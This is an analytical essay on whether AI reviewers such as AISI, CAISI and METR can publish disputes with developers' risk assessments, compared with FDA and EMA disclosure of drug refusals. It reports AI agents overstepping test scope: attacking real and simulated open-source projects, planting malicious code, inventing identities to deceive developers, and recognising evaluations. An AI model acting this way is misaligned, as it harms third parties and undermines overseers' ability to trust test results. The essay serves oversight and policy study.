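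AISI told organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, but not whether Anthropic had judged the danger correctly. Its later work followed the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026), AISI reported in May that recent models had exceeded its estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing, which it had already revised from a doubling every eight months to one every 4.7 months. This is useful evidence about the pace of progress, but readers must work out for themselves what it means for any one company's risk assessment.

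The institute was more critical in August, after its agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that ten of the 122 runs went wrong. Nine of these were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 (about 21 percent), and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3 percent). The gap is less informative than it looks, because most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project.

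AISI also criticised itself for not monitoring the agents as they worked and for misconfiguring some tasks so that the agent believed it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. OpenAI, in its own account, also points out that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. The two organisations appear to agree on what happened.

So a voluntary reviewer can publish embarrassing facts about named models from companies it depends on. But AISI would have struggled to keep this incident quiet, because outsiders had seen the malicious code and AISI had to notify GitHub and the people affected. A reviewer's doubt about the reasoning in a confidential risk assessment is easier to keep quiet, because no outsiders have seen it or need to be notified.

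### AISI's findings inside OpenAI's system card

When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card that describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. Some cards include government findings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, for example, has separate sections on cyber tests by CAISI and AISI. CyberScoop reported that an earlier OpenAI post described two new security weaknesses found through the company's work with NIST. In these cases the developer decides how to present the reviewer's work.

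The most revealing example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026. In its opening summary, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developer intends. OpenAI also found it better at "staying within its authorized scope". When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks with each model, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in very difficult hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

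AISI's findings appear much later in the card. The institute simulated cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be connected by accident. Astra sometimes responded by attacking open-source projects outside the challenge, for instance by inventing identities to deceive their developers. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. No real project was at risk, because other AI models simulated every response.

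To its credit, OpenAI published these numbers along with AISI's examples. But the section does not compare Astra with earlier OpenAI models, and the opening summary omits AISI's result. AISI reported in its own post on 28 September that Astra carries out this kind of attack in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

That finding is in clear tension with OpenAI's claim about scope, but both can be true. A model might leave one kind of shortcut alone and still take another. Astra also often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, and AISI did not know how much this affected the model's behaviour. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly recognised as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the comparison may not have been ready, and nothing suggests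 that OpenAI kept it out.

Readers who found both documents learned that a government test and a company's tests had produced conflicting results, but not whether AISI thought OpenAI's overall conclusion was wrong. A private evaluator, Apollo Research, came closer to disputing that conclusion in the same card. Apollo had three days with the model, Astra, and recorded low rates of misbehaviour. But Astra recognised that it was being tested so often that Apollo did not regard those rates as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

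### CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and other Chinese models

CAISI has been much more willing to contradict Chinese developers. Its first report on DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, has "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" in its title. The Office of Senator Budd cited this report on security weaknesses in June 2026.

In the second report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explicitly disagreed with the developer. DeepSeek's own data put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sides had used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

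CAISI took some care to be fair. It committed to its tests in advance, so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check its set-up. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, so they cannot check part of the disagreement for themselves.

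In July 2026 CAISI went further with the layout of its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. The report has one table for each topic, containing CAISI's assessment, its results and the developer's claims, so readers can see who claims what and on what grounds. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Directly underneath, CAISI commented that the model had scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

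The same table lists no safeguard results reported by Z.ai. CAISI found that the model never refused to help develop software exploits in ten test tasks, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. These findings criticize the model, but they do not contradict a risk assessment, because Z.ai had published no safeguard results. CAISI's disagreements with Chinese developers are about whether a model is as good as its maker says, whereas in the usual safety dispute a reviewer suspects that a model is more dangerous than its maker says.

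CAISI may have been candid for two reasons, which are hard to separate. The first is legal and practical. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI needed no access agreement and had no confidential material to protect. It ran DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and neither company could retaliate by withholding its next model. The second is political. The US government competes with China over AI and benefits from showing that American models are better. Every model in these reports is both open-weight and Chinese, so comparing the reports with CAISI's treatment of American companies cannot show which reason matters more. A critical report on an American open-weight model would help settle the question, but all the model evaluations since 2025 in NIST's list of the centre's news are of Chinese models.

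Events in July 2026 suggest that politics affects what government reviewers publish. A month after the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment, and a joint report with AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed six days later. In practice, the halt did not cover Chinese models. The Kimi K3 report appeared four days before the deadline for its developer, Moonshot AI, to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The reviewers therefore criticised a developer's safeguards before the weights were due to be public, although customers could already use the model.

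A political motive does not make CAISI's measurements wrong. AISI, which has less reason to promote American companies, found in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 falls in that range, since it matched the model's cyber abilities to those of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

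The GLM-5.2 report also suggests that access agreements let CAISI publish at least some results it obtains through special access. Its appendix contains scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, a configuration unavailable to ordinary customers. On a test of exploit development, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. However, CAISI published these results for comparison with a Chinese model, not to assess the American developers' conclusions about their own risks.

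### The export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic's decision to release Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic launched the models on 9 June. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both three days later, and that Anthropic said it would disable them for all customers. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to Conner's article on the US licensing system.

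The stated reason, national security, became public alongside Anthropic's announcement that it was withdrawing the models, not through a government evaluation. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes no evaluation of either model. The secrecy rule for export-control work would have covered the department's detailed reasons anyway.

Those two words do not show what the government disagreed with. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, the order allowed only citizens to have access. That suggests the government was worried about who could use the models. It could have accepted every figure in Anthropic's risk assessment and still decided that foreigners should not have the models. It could also have found a weakness in the safeguards that Anthropic had missed. An outside expert would want to know which, because a weakness in the safeguards would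 have mattered to American customers too.

The public also learned little about why the government changed its mind. On 1 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Axios that "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked", according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). In the quoted remarks, he did not specify what the government had asked for or whether the request concerned the June order. Anthropic was also in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which in March had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Two days after Lutnick spoke, a Pentagon official said that the label still applied. Because the two departments took opposite positions in public, it is difficult to tell how much of the June decision, if any, rested on technical judgement.

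### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

METR, a private reviewer, has published far more about its reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the section containing this argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

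METR said the survey had too few participants and offered answers that were too coarse, and that its own earlier research had shown people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. It also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticized the threat model too, because AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. If METR had published only a one-word verdict, it would have been "agree", and readers would not have learned about the survey.

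Publishing two versions of the review was also useful. Because Anthropic planned to revise its report, METR released both its original review, which it recommended, and an updated one that anticipated the changes. Under the *Sierra Club* ruling, a federal agency could probably have kept its first criticism secret as an unfinished draft.

METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) lists evidence carried over from an earlier review, some of it confidential. This evidence includes a report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on confidential evidence, so readers know which judgements they cannot check.

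METR also reviews developers' redactions. In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work, together with one internal review and one by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put that risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were on balance justified and that the public version marked them accurately. It also published its main disagreement, that Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning in harmful ways without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. This slightly reduced METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low. When METR reviewed another sabotage report in March 2026, it again had the unredacted text and again listed its disagreements.

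OpenAI has accepted a similar arrangement. Sato, a METR employee, said that METR had removed details of a checklist about OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report from its public report on GPT-5. He said the removals had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. But he thought this kind of company review was acceptable partly because the report was not meant as a formal oversight tool.

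Like AISI and CAISI, METR depends on developers for access, so dependence alone does not prevent a reviewer from publishing a detailed disagreement. But METR has an easier job in other ways, because official secrecy laws do not bind it and customers or investors may react less strongly to its criticism than to a government's. METR also reached the same overall conclusion as Anthropic in both reviews where the company's conclusion is quoted above. It is much less certain how a developer would treat a reviewer that rejected its overall conclusion.

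### What can readers infer from silence?

If a government reviewer examines a model but publishes nothing about the developer's risk assessment, that may or may not be a bad sign, depending on what the reviewer normally publishes.

Imagine 100 reviews in which the reviewer disagrees with the developer 30 times. It publishes 90 percent of its agreements but only 10 percent of its disagreements. Of the 70 agreements, 7 stay unpublished, and of the 30 disagreements, 27 do. The public therefore sees silence in 34 cases, and 27 of those hide a disagreement:

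0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79 percent

When the reviewer is silent, the probability of disagreement rises from 30 to 79 percent. If the reviewer never published anything, all 100 cases would look the same from outside, and the probability would stay at 30 percent. The next table keeps the initial 30 percent and varies the reviewer's publishing habits.

| Agreements published | Disagreements published | Probability that silence hides a disagreement |
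|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |
| None | None | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 8% |

How much readers can infer from a reviewer's silence depends on the difference between the two publication rates. In the reports discussed here, AISI neither endorses nor rejects a developer's risk conclusion, so its practice is close to the row in which the reviewer publishes nothing. Its silence about Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview is therefore no evidence of a hidden dispute. If AISI began to endorse some assessments publicly, readers would have good reason to worry about the ones it did not endorse.

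Silence can also mean that nobody reviewed the model. Suppose there are another 100 models the reviewer never examined, and outsiders cannot tell them from the rest. The number of silent cases rises to 134, but still only 27 of them, about 20 percent, involve an undisclosed disagreement. A reviewer could make its silence easier to interpret just by publishing a list of the models it had reviewed.

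All these rates are invented, and the public record cannot supply real ones because outsiders cannot count unpublished disagreements. It is also unclear what should count as a disagreement. METR objected to some of the evidence or reasoning in every Anthropic report described above, but it accepted the conclusion at least twice. Its rate of disagreement could be 100 percent if any objection counts, and close to zero if only rejecting the conclusion does. To estimate the rate for a government reviewer, someone with access to its files would have to choose a definition and then count the disagreements it never published.

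## Does publishing disagreements harm oversight? What medicines regulators found

Outsiders cannot count the disagreements that an AI reviewer keeps confidential, but medicines regulators have provided some evidence from their own files. In 2015, staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared the agency's confidential refusal letters with what companies had told the public. The companies had left out about six in seven of the agency's objections. There is much less evidence that publishing criticism makes companies cooperate less, and nobody appears to have measured that effect for medicines or AI.

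### What each side predicts

Defenders of secrecy expect that developers will share less if they think their files may become public, and that competitors will learn from published criticism without paying for the work behind it. They also expect investors and customers to react to findings that the reviewer might later drop, so a company could lose business over a fault it never had or has already fixed.

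Critics reply that when a reviewer keeps quiet, the company can describe the reviewer's view however suits it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is a mild example from AI. It left AISI's awkward result out of the opening summary and reported it much later in the document.

Both sides could be right. But the critics' prediction is easier to test, because a researcher only has to compare a confidential document with the company's public statement. Testing the other side's prediction requires finding out what companies would have shared if the reviewer had kept quiet.

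### What companies told the public about refusals

When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems and often explains how to fix them. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the agency, and five colleagues studied 61 of these letters, sent between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements, each describing one problem, and looked for matching statements in the companies' press releases. Their results appeared in the medical journal *BMJ*, and *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) gives the main figures.

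| What the FDA had told the company | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| Problems with whether the drug works | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| Problems with safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| A new trial is needed for safety or efficacy | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| More deaths among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 (14%) |

The last row is the most troubling. Seven drugs had a higher death rate in trials, and only one press release mentioned it, though patients and investors would want to know. A higher death rate in a trial can be due to chance, so it does not prove that the drugs were killing people.

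The 14 percent figure can make the press releases look less informative than they were, because the study counted every problem equally. A press release that described the two most serious problems out of twenty would score only 10 percent but might still inform readers fairly well. The figure for new trials is stronger evidence of poor disclosure, because a new trial can delay a drug by years and 13 of the 32 companies did not mention that they needed one.

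The researchers also worked for the agency and favoured publishing the letters. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), two lawyers described the study as part of an FDA campaign to publish them. That is a reason to read the study's recommendations with care, but it doesn't explain away the missing deaths.

A later study by FDA staff found even less disclosure. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 letters in which the agency had declined to begin a full review. The letters gave 644 reasons, most of them scientific rather than clerical. Companies disclosed only 16 of the letters and 35 of the reasons.

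### The FDA starts publishing its refusals

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters. Companies objected that this would illegally reveal confidential information, and the agency dropped the idea. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the FDA, also decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that he later said the agency lacked the staff to redact the letters, and that industry's objections had never been the issue.

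On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters, explaining that companies often misrepresent its reasons and citing the 2015 study. But Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that all of these letters concerned drugs that had since won approval, and that most were already on the agency's website. The larger change came on 4 September, when the agency released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. It also promised to publish new letters promptly (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*).

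The FDA blacks out much of the detail about manufacturing and product quality, but less about clinical trials and statistics, according to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026). The agency leaves in the company and product names.

Publication sometimes clearly gave the public more information. PharmaVoice reports that one letter revealed discrepancies between what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about a refusal and what the FDA had written. Another letter concerned Ascelia Pharma, which makes a drug that helps doctors see liver lesions on scans. Ascelia had at first said only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and product documentation. The letter showed that one group of specialists had read the scans and not found the drug superior, and that Ascelia had then hired new readers. The FDA thought knowledge of the earlier results might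 have biased the new readers' training. Days after the letter appeared, Ascelia published a longer account saying that the new readers had known nothing of the earlier results, so outsiders could compare the two arguments.

Redaction can make a letter nearly useless. The FDA's published letter to Galderma, the maker of a Botox competitor, was less informative than Galderma's own announcement. It said little more than that inspectors had found deficiencies at a factory.

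This evidence shows little about how publication affects markets. Galderma's shares fell by almost 6 percent after the company announced the refusal, so the fall is not evidence about the effect of publishing the letter. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, called investors' reaction to the FDA's policy "unanimously positive", according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026). Investors may like having the information even if it hurts some of the companies they own.

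### The legal challenge to the FDA's policy

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the Trade Secrets Act, the Freedom of Information Act and the agency's own regulations, and that the FDA had changed its policy without explaining why. According to the summary of the evidence in *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), at least 36 of 127 letters about unapproved applications revealed an application that nobody had publicly acknowledged, which the FDA's regulations forbid. The firm also said that in four letters the agency had left in clinical details that would be highly valuable to competitors.

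Covington also argued that the letters give competitors a "roadmap" for avoiding the same mistakes. The FDA agrees that other companies can learn from the letters, but counts this as a benefit. The policy writer Adam Kroetsch, who defends publication in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* (Kroetsch, 2026), adds that some of those mistakes involve trials on human volunteers. He argues that if one company's failed trial can spare other volunteers a similar one, the agency owes it to them to share the lesson.

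The petition's most relevant argument to AI reviewers is that the FDA's reasoning is "inextricably linked" to the confidential data it discusses. If so, a reviewer cannot easily separate its own opinion from the company's secrets. Kroetsch partly agrees, because the FDA develops its standards one application at a time and general guidance loses much of the detail. But the argument is stronger for an explanation of why a trial's design failed, which may reveal the design, than for a statement like "the trial does not show that the drug works", which reveals very little. American courts have made a similar distinction in freedom-of-information cases by asking whether a reader could work out the company's data from the agency's comments.

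BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* reports that the company mainly asked for notice before each release and 10 days to object. It did not insist that the FDA stop publishing altogether. Advance notice would catch some mistakes, but Kroetsch expects companies to fight hardest over the agency's advice and reasoning, which are also the most useful parts of the letters.

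The FDA stopped publishing letters in April and confirmed this only in July. Days later it released 14 more, and a spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency had been working on how it redacts them. The agency also planned to propose a rule in October that would "clarify and expand" the commissioner's discretion to publish, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026). The rule would end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential, but the agency would still redact trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The FDA has also asked Congress for explicit authority. These steps suggest that it is not entirely confident in its current legal position, although no court appears to have ruled on it.

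The policy had also lost its main advocate when Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. In October the FDA used *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) to renew its commitment to publication. By 12 November it appeared to have paused the releases again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

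### Europe publishes refusals and dissents

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU market, has a firmer legal basis for publishing. Regulation 726/2004 requires it to publish its assessment report when a medicine is approved, after removing commercially confidential information. The regulation also requires the reasons for a refusal to be made public. If a company withdraws its application after the agency has written an assessment report, the agency still publishes the report, including any criticism.

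The FDA's letters are "raw and granular but redacted", while the EMA's reports are closer to a narrative, according to a comparison described in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026). The EMA makes companies justify the redactions they want, then decides whether to accept them. Gabriela Lenarczyk, one of the researchers who made the comparison, suggests that the FDA do the same. She and her colleagues also want the FDA to publish a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable.

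The EMA also publishes disagreements among its own experts. If one of its scientific committees fails to reach a consensus, the regulation requires the committee's opinion to include the majority's position and the "divergent positions", with reasons. For a new medicine, the agency attaches the dissenting statement to its published report, usually with the names of the members who signed it. A member who would have refused a drug that the majority approved is disagreeing with the company as well as with colleagues. The outside experts who test models for the AI Office have no comparable right to have their dissent published.

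Companies have challenged the EMA's openness in court. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020, case C-175/18 P), someone had used Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, to request a report on a clinical trial of PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA decided to release the report with some passages removed, and PTC sued to stop the release, arguing that the whole report was confidential.

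The Court of Justice rejected that claim. It held that the EMA did not have to presume that such reports were confidential and could examine each document individually, according to the court's press release. A company that objects must explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose release would harm it (Court of Justice of the EU, *La Cour confirme le droit d'accès aux documents*, 2020). The judges did not follow the opinion of their adviser, Advocate General Hogan (Bristows, *The Court of Justice confirms the EMA's approach to transparency*).

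In companies' favour, the Court of Justice found that the lower court had made a legal error by looking for serious commercial harm, according to The IPKat's *The right of public to access documents* (2020). A smaller harm can be enough if the risk is reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical. PTC still lost because it had not shown which passages would cause such harm.

An AI developer that marks a whole model report "confidential" would be in a similar position if the AI Office chose to examine the report passage by passage. But the judgment does not require the AI Office to do that, because it lets agencies rely on a presumption of confidentiality where one applies. PTC's court case also delayed the release. A judge suspended it while the case was under way, and the final ruling came more than four years after the EMA's decision.

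### What carries over to AI

The finding about selective disclosure probably applies best to AI. AI developers have the same reasons as drug companies to leave reviewers' criticism out of their public statements, and fewer outsiders can check their claims. How much they leave out is unknown, because nobody has compared a set of confidential AI reviews with those statements. AISI or CAISI could run such a study on its own files and publish only the totals, as the FDA's researchers did.

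The FDA redacts much of the manufacturing detail and leaves more of the clinical criticism. An AI reviewer could likewise redact the details of safeguards and leave its criticism of the evidence, such as a complaint that the developer ran too few tests.

Publication may matter more for AI than for drugs. A drug that the FDA has refused is normally not on sale in the United States, so publishing the refusal letter mainly helps investors, other companies and people in trials. But millions of people may already be using an AI model when a reviewer disputes its risk assessment.

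Other differences favour secrecy. A drug company has to give its data to the FDA or the EMA to sell in the US or the EU, so it cannot punish a regulator for an unwelcome report by withholding its next drug from review. An AI developer could punish AISI or CAISI by withholding its next model, though it could not do this so easily to the AI Office.

Drug companies also have other protection from competitors. PTC had ten years of market exclusivity for its drug, and patents protect many medicines even after their details become public. AI developers rely more heavily on secrecy, so publishing a training method or classifier design could harm a developer more than publishing a trial result harms a drug company. Publishing a statement such as "We rate this risk as moderate" would do the developer much less harm, because a competitor cannot build anything with it.

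Security is the other large difference. Publishing a weakness in a model's safeguards can help someone attack the model before the developer fixes it, while a criminal can do little with the news that a drug trial's scan readers were badly trained. Medicines regulators have little experience with this problem, so their record is a poor guide to how much an AI reviewer can safely publish about safeguards.

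### Has publication made companies cooperate less?

No study appears to show that publishing disagreements has harmed oversight. Kroetsch found little research on the effects of publishing refusals, and the few existing studies do not apply well to the FDA's new policy. The EMA has published its assessments for many years and companies still apply to it, but they have to if they want to sell across the EU.

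A better test would measure what companies do voluntarily. Many meet FDA staff before starting a trial to ask what evidence the agency will want. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publishing the letters may hinder discussion between the agency and companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*. If she is right, companies might request fewer meetings or ask less candid questions. Researchers could compare the meetings before and after September 2025, but the policy is very new and the pauses make it hard to study.

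So far, the drug industry's visible response has come through legal channels. An unnamed company petitioned the FDA, and the agency stopped publishing for about three months, though it has not said that the petition caused the pause. The episode suggests that a reviewer that lacks clear legal authority or enough staff to redact documents may struggle to keep publishing, even when companies cannot withdraw their cooperation.

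The few AI cases point in different directions. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September 2026, weeks after AISI published an embarrassing incident report about an earlier Mythos model. The timing fits the argument for secrecy, but the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI, which explains the decision at least as well. METR published a disagreement with Anthropic in October 2025 and still received the unredacted text of another sabotage report the following March. But METR had accepted the company's overall conclusion, so this was a weak test of whether publishing disagreements reduces access.

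The fear of losing access is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is strongest for AISI and CAISI. It gives them a reason to agree on publication terms before they receive a model. It is a weak reason for the AI Office to stay silent, because the law requires developers to answer its requests.

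## How can a reviewer publish a disagreement without breaking its duties?

A reviewer can usually publish its conclusion and some of its reasons, provided they don't reveal the developer's secrets and the reviewer hasn't agreed to let the developer veto publication.

Suppose a developer rates the risk that its new model will help with cyberattacks as low. Its confidential risk assessment puts the chance of serious harm at 1 percent a year. A government reviewer reads the assessment, tests the model and estimates the chance at 8 percent. The reviewer records its reasons in an eight-sentence memo.

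The developer has announced the model and published the "low" rating and a description of its threat model, but not the 1 percent figure. General release is a month away, though a few customers already have access. The memo contains nothing classified. The reviewer has made no promises about publication, and the European Commission has not opened formal proceedings.

### One memo under three legal systems

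The table treats the memo as if the AI Office, AISI and CAISI had each written it. "After consultation" means the reviewer should hear the developer's objections before it decides. "Protected" means the reviewer normally needs at least the developer's consent. No court has ruled on a memo like this, and a question mark shows where lawyers could reasonably disagree.

| Sentence in the memo | AI Office (EU) | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | Reason |
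|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not accept that this model's cyber risk is low." | Publishable? | Publishable | Publishable | The reviewer's opinion of a published rating |
| "The developer puts the yearly chance of serious harm at 1 percent, and we put it at 8 percent." | After consultation? | After consultation? | After consultation? | The 8 percent is the reviewer's own, but the 1 percent comes from the confidential file |
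| "In the developer's tests, the model completed 31 percent of attack tasks." | Protected | Protected | Protected | Unpublished company data |
| "In our tests, it completed 52 percent." | After consultation? | After consultation? | After consultation? | The reviewer's own result, but from an unreleased model |
| "The developer considers only amateurs acting alone and leaves out criminal groups." | Publishable? | Publishable | Publishable | Criticism of a published threat model |
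| "The filter checks each message separately, so it misses requests split across several." | Protected | Protected | Protected | A private design detail that could also help an attacker |
| "Northmere Water already uses the model." | Protected | Protected | Protected | A private business relationship |
| "The developer should delay the release." | After consultation? | Publishable | Publishable? | The reviewer's opinion, but possibly part of an official decision |

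The AI Office can probably publish its opinions, but no court has yet applied Article 78 to a reviewer's own views.

It is less clear whether a reviewer may publish the 1 percent figure. The developer kept it private, but it may add little to the published word "low". In Britain, the developer would normally have to show that disclosure harmed it. In the United States, it would have to show that an estimate of danger is itself commercial information. A reviewer can avoid this dispute by publishing only its own estimate of 8 percent.

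Government staff produced the 52 percent score, but they did so by examining something a company had supplied. American courts faced the same problem in cases about hearing aids and raisins. British and EU law are no clearer on this point.

Calling for a delay is riskiest for the AI Office, because the European Commission could turn the recommendation into an order. The Commission's 2026 regulation on AI proceedings lets it keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the AI Act. A developer could treat a public call for delay as such a measure, imposed without a hearing. CAISI's recommendation would become secret if it formed part of an export-control decision. AISI could lawfully publish its recommendation, but it has said that it is not responsible for release decisions, so ministers might prefer to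 leave the recommendation out.

### The version that could be released

After hearing the developer, a cautious reviewer could publish this:

> We disagree with the conclusion of the developer's published assessment that this model's cyber risk is low. We estimate an 8 percent chance each year that the model will contribute to serious harm. The developer considered only amateurs acting alone, but we think criminal groups are the greater danger. Our own tests and our examination of the safeguards also support this estimate, but we are withholding the details. We think the developer should delay the release.

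Without the 1 percent figure, a reader cannot see that the two estimates differ by a factor of eight. Some readers might think that the developer would call 8 percent "low" too, and that the dispute is only about a word. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance of serious harm within three years would be about 3 percent on the developer's estimate and 22 percent on the reviewer's:

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

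1 − 0.92³ ≈ 0.22

The missing test scores matter most to outside experts. With both scores and a description of the tests, an expert could ask whether the reviewer got more out of the model than the developer did or just set easier tasks. Without the detail about the filter, it is hard to judge how long a delay the repair would need. Most readers don't need the customer's name, and the reviewer can ask the developer to warn that customer privately.

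An expert can still argue about criminal groups, since that requires no secret data. Journalists and customers can also ask the developer what number it meant by "low".

### Agreeing on publication before access

The result changes if the reviewer has signed a restrictive agreement. The terms that bind AISI and CAISI are not public, but some that bind private evaluators are.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. One excerpt allows testers to publish their research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. The contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work testers produce with those models. A tester bound by it could not publish the 52 percent score without permission. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the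 quoted clause does not limit its approval to those grounds. In a survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI also said it makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards, although it shows evaluators any summary of their findings before release.

Anthropic had a similar power over METR's criticism of its argument about automated research. According to the appendix of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review. It did neither, although METR had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none appeared. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not veto them.

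METR got better terms for a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. Each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could use and received a courtesy draft a week before the planned publication date.

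But any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the use of its information. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its choices. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Better contract terms would not have prevented this, because METR was censoring itself.

A government reviewer could keep developers from withdrawing unnoticed by publishing a list of the reviews it has started and the developers that have withdrawn. If a model is secret, the reviewer would have to wait until the developer announced the model before listing its review.

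Developers might refuse access on such terms. Four large companies accepted METR's terms, though with the right to leave. Anthropic kept working with METR after METR published its criticism in May 2026, and METR released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. But METR had accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, so refusal remains a serious concern for a voluntary reviewer whose estimate is 8 percent when the developer's is 1 percent.

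### Checking facts without controlling the conclusion

A developer has a fair claim to read the memo before the public does. The reviewer may have tested an old version of the model or misread a chart. If the 52 percent score came from a model with its filter switched off and the memo leaves that out, readers will misjudge the product. The developer may also know that a sentence that looks harmless would help an attacker.

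None of this gives the developer the right to approve the 8 percent estimate. The developer can argue that the figure is too high, and if the argument is good, the reviewer should change both its mind and its text. But if the developer can remove the figure even when its argument hasn't persuaded the reviewer, the developer has a veto.

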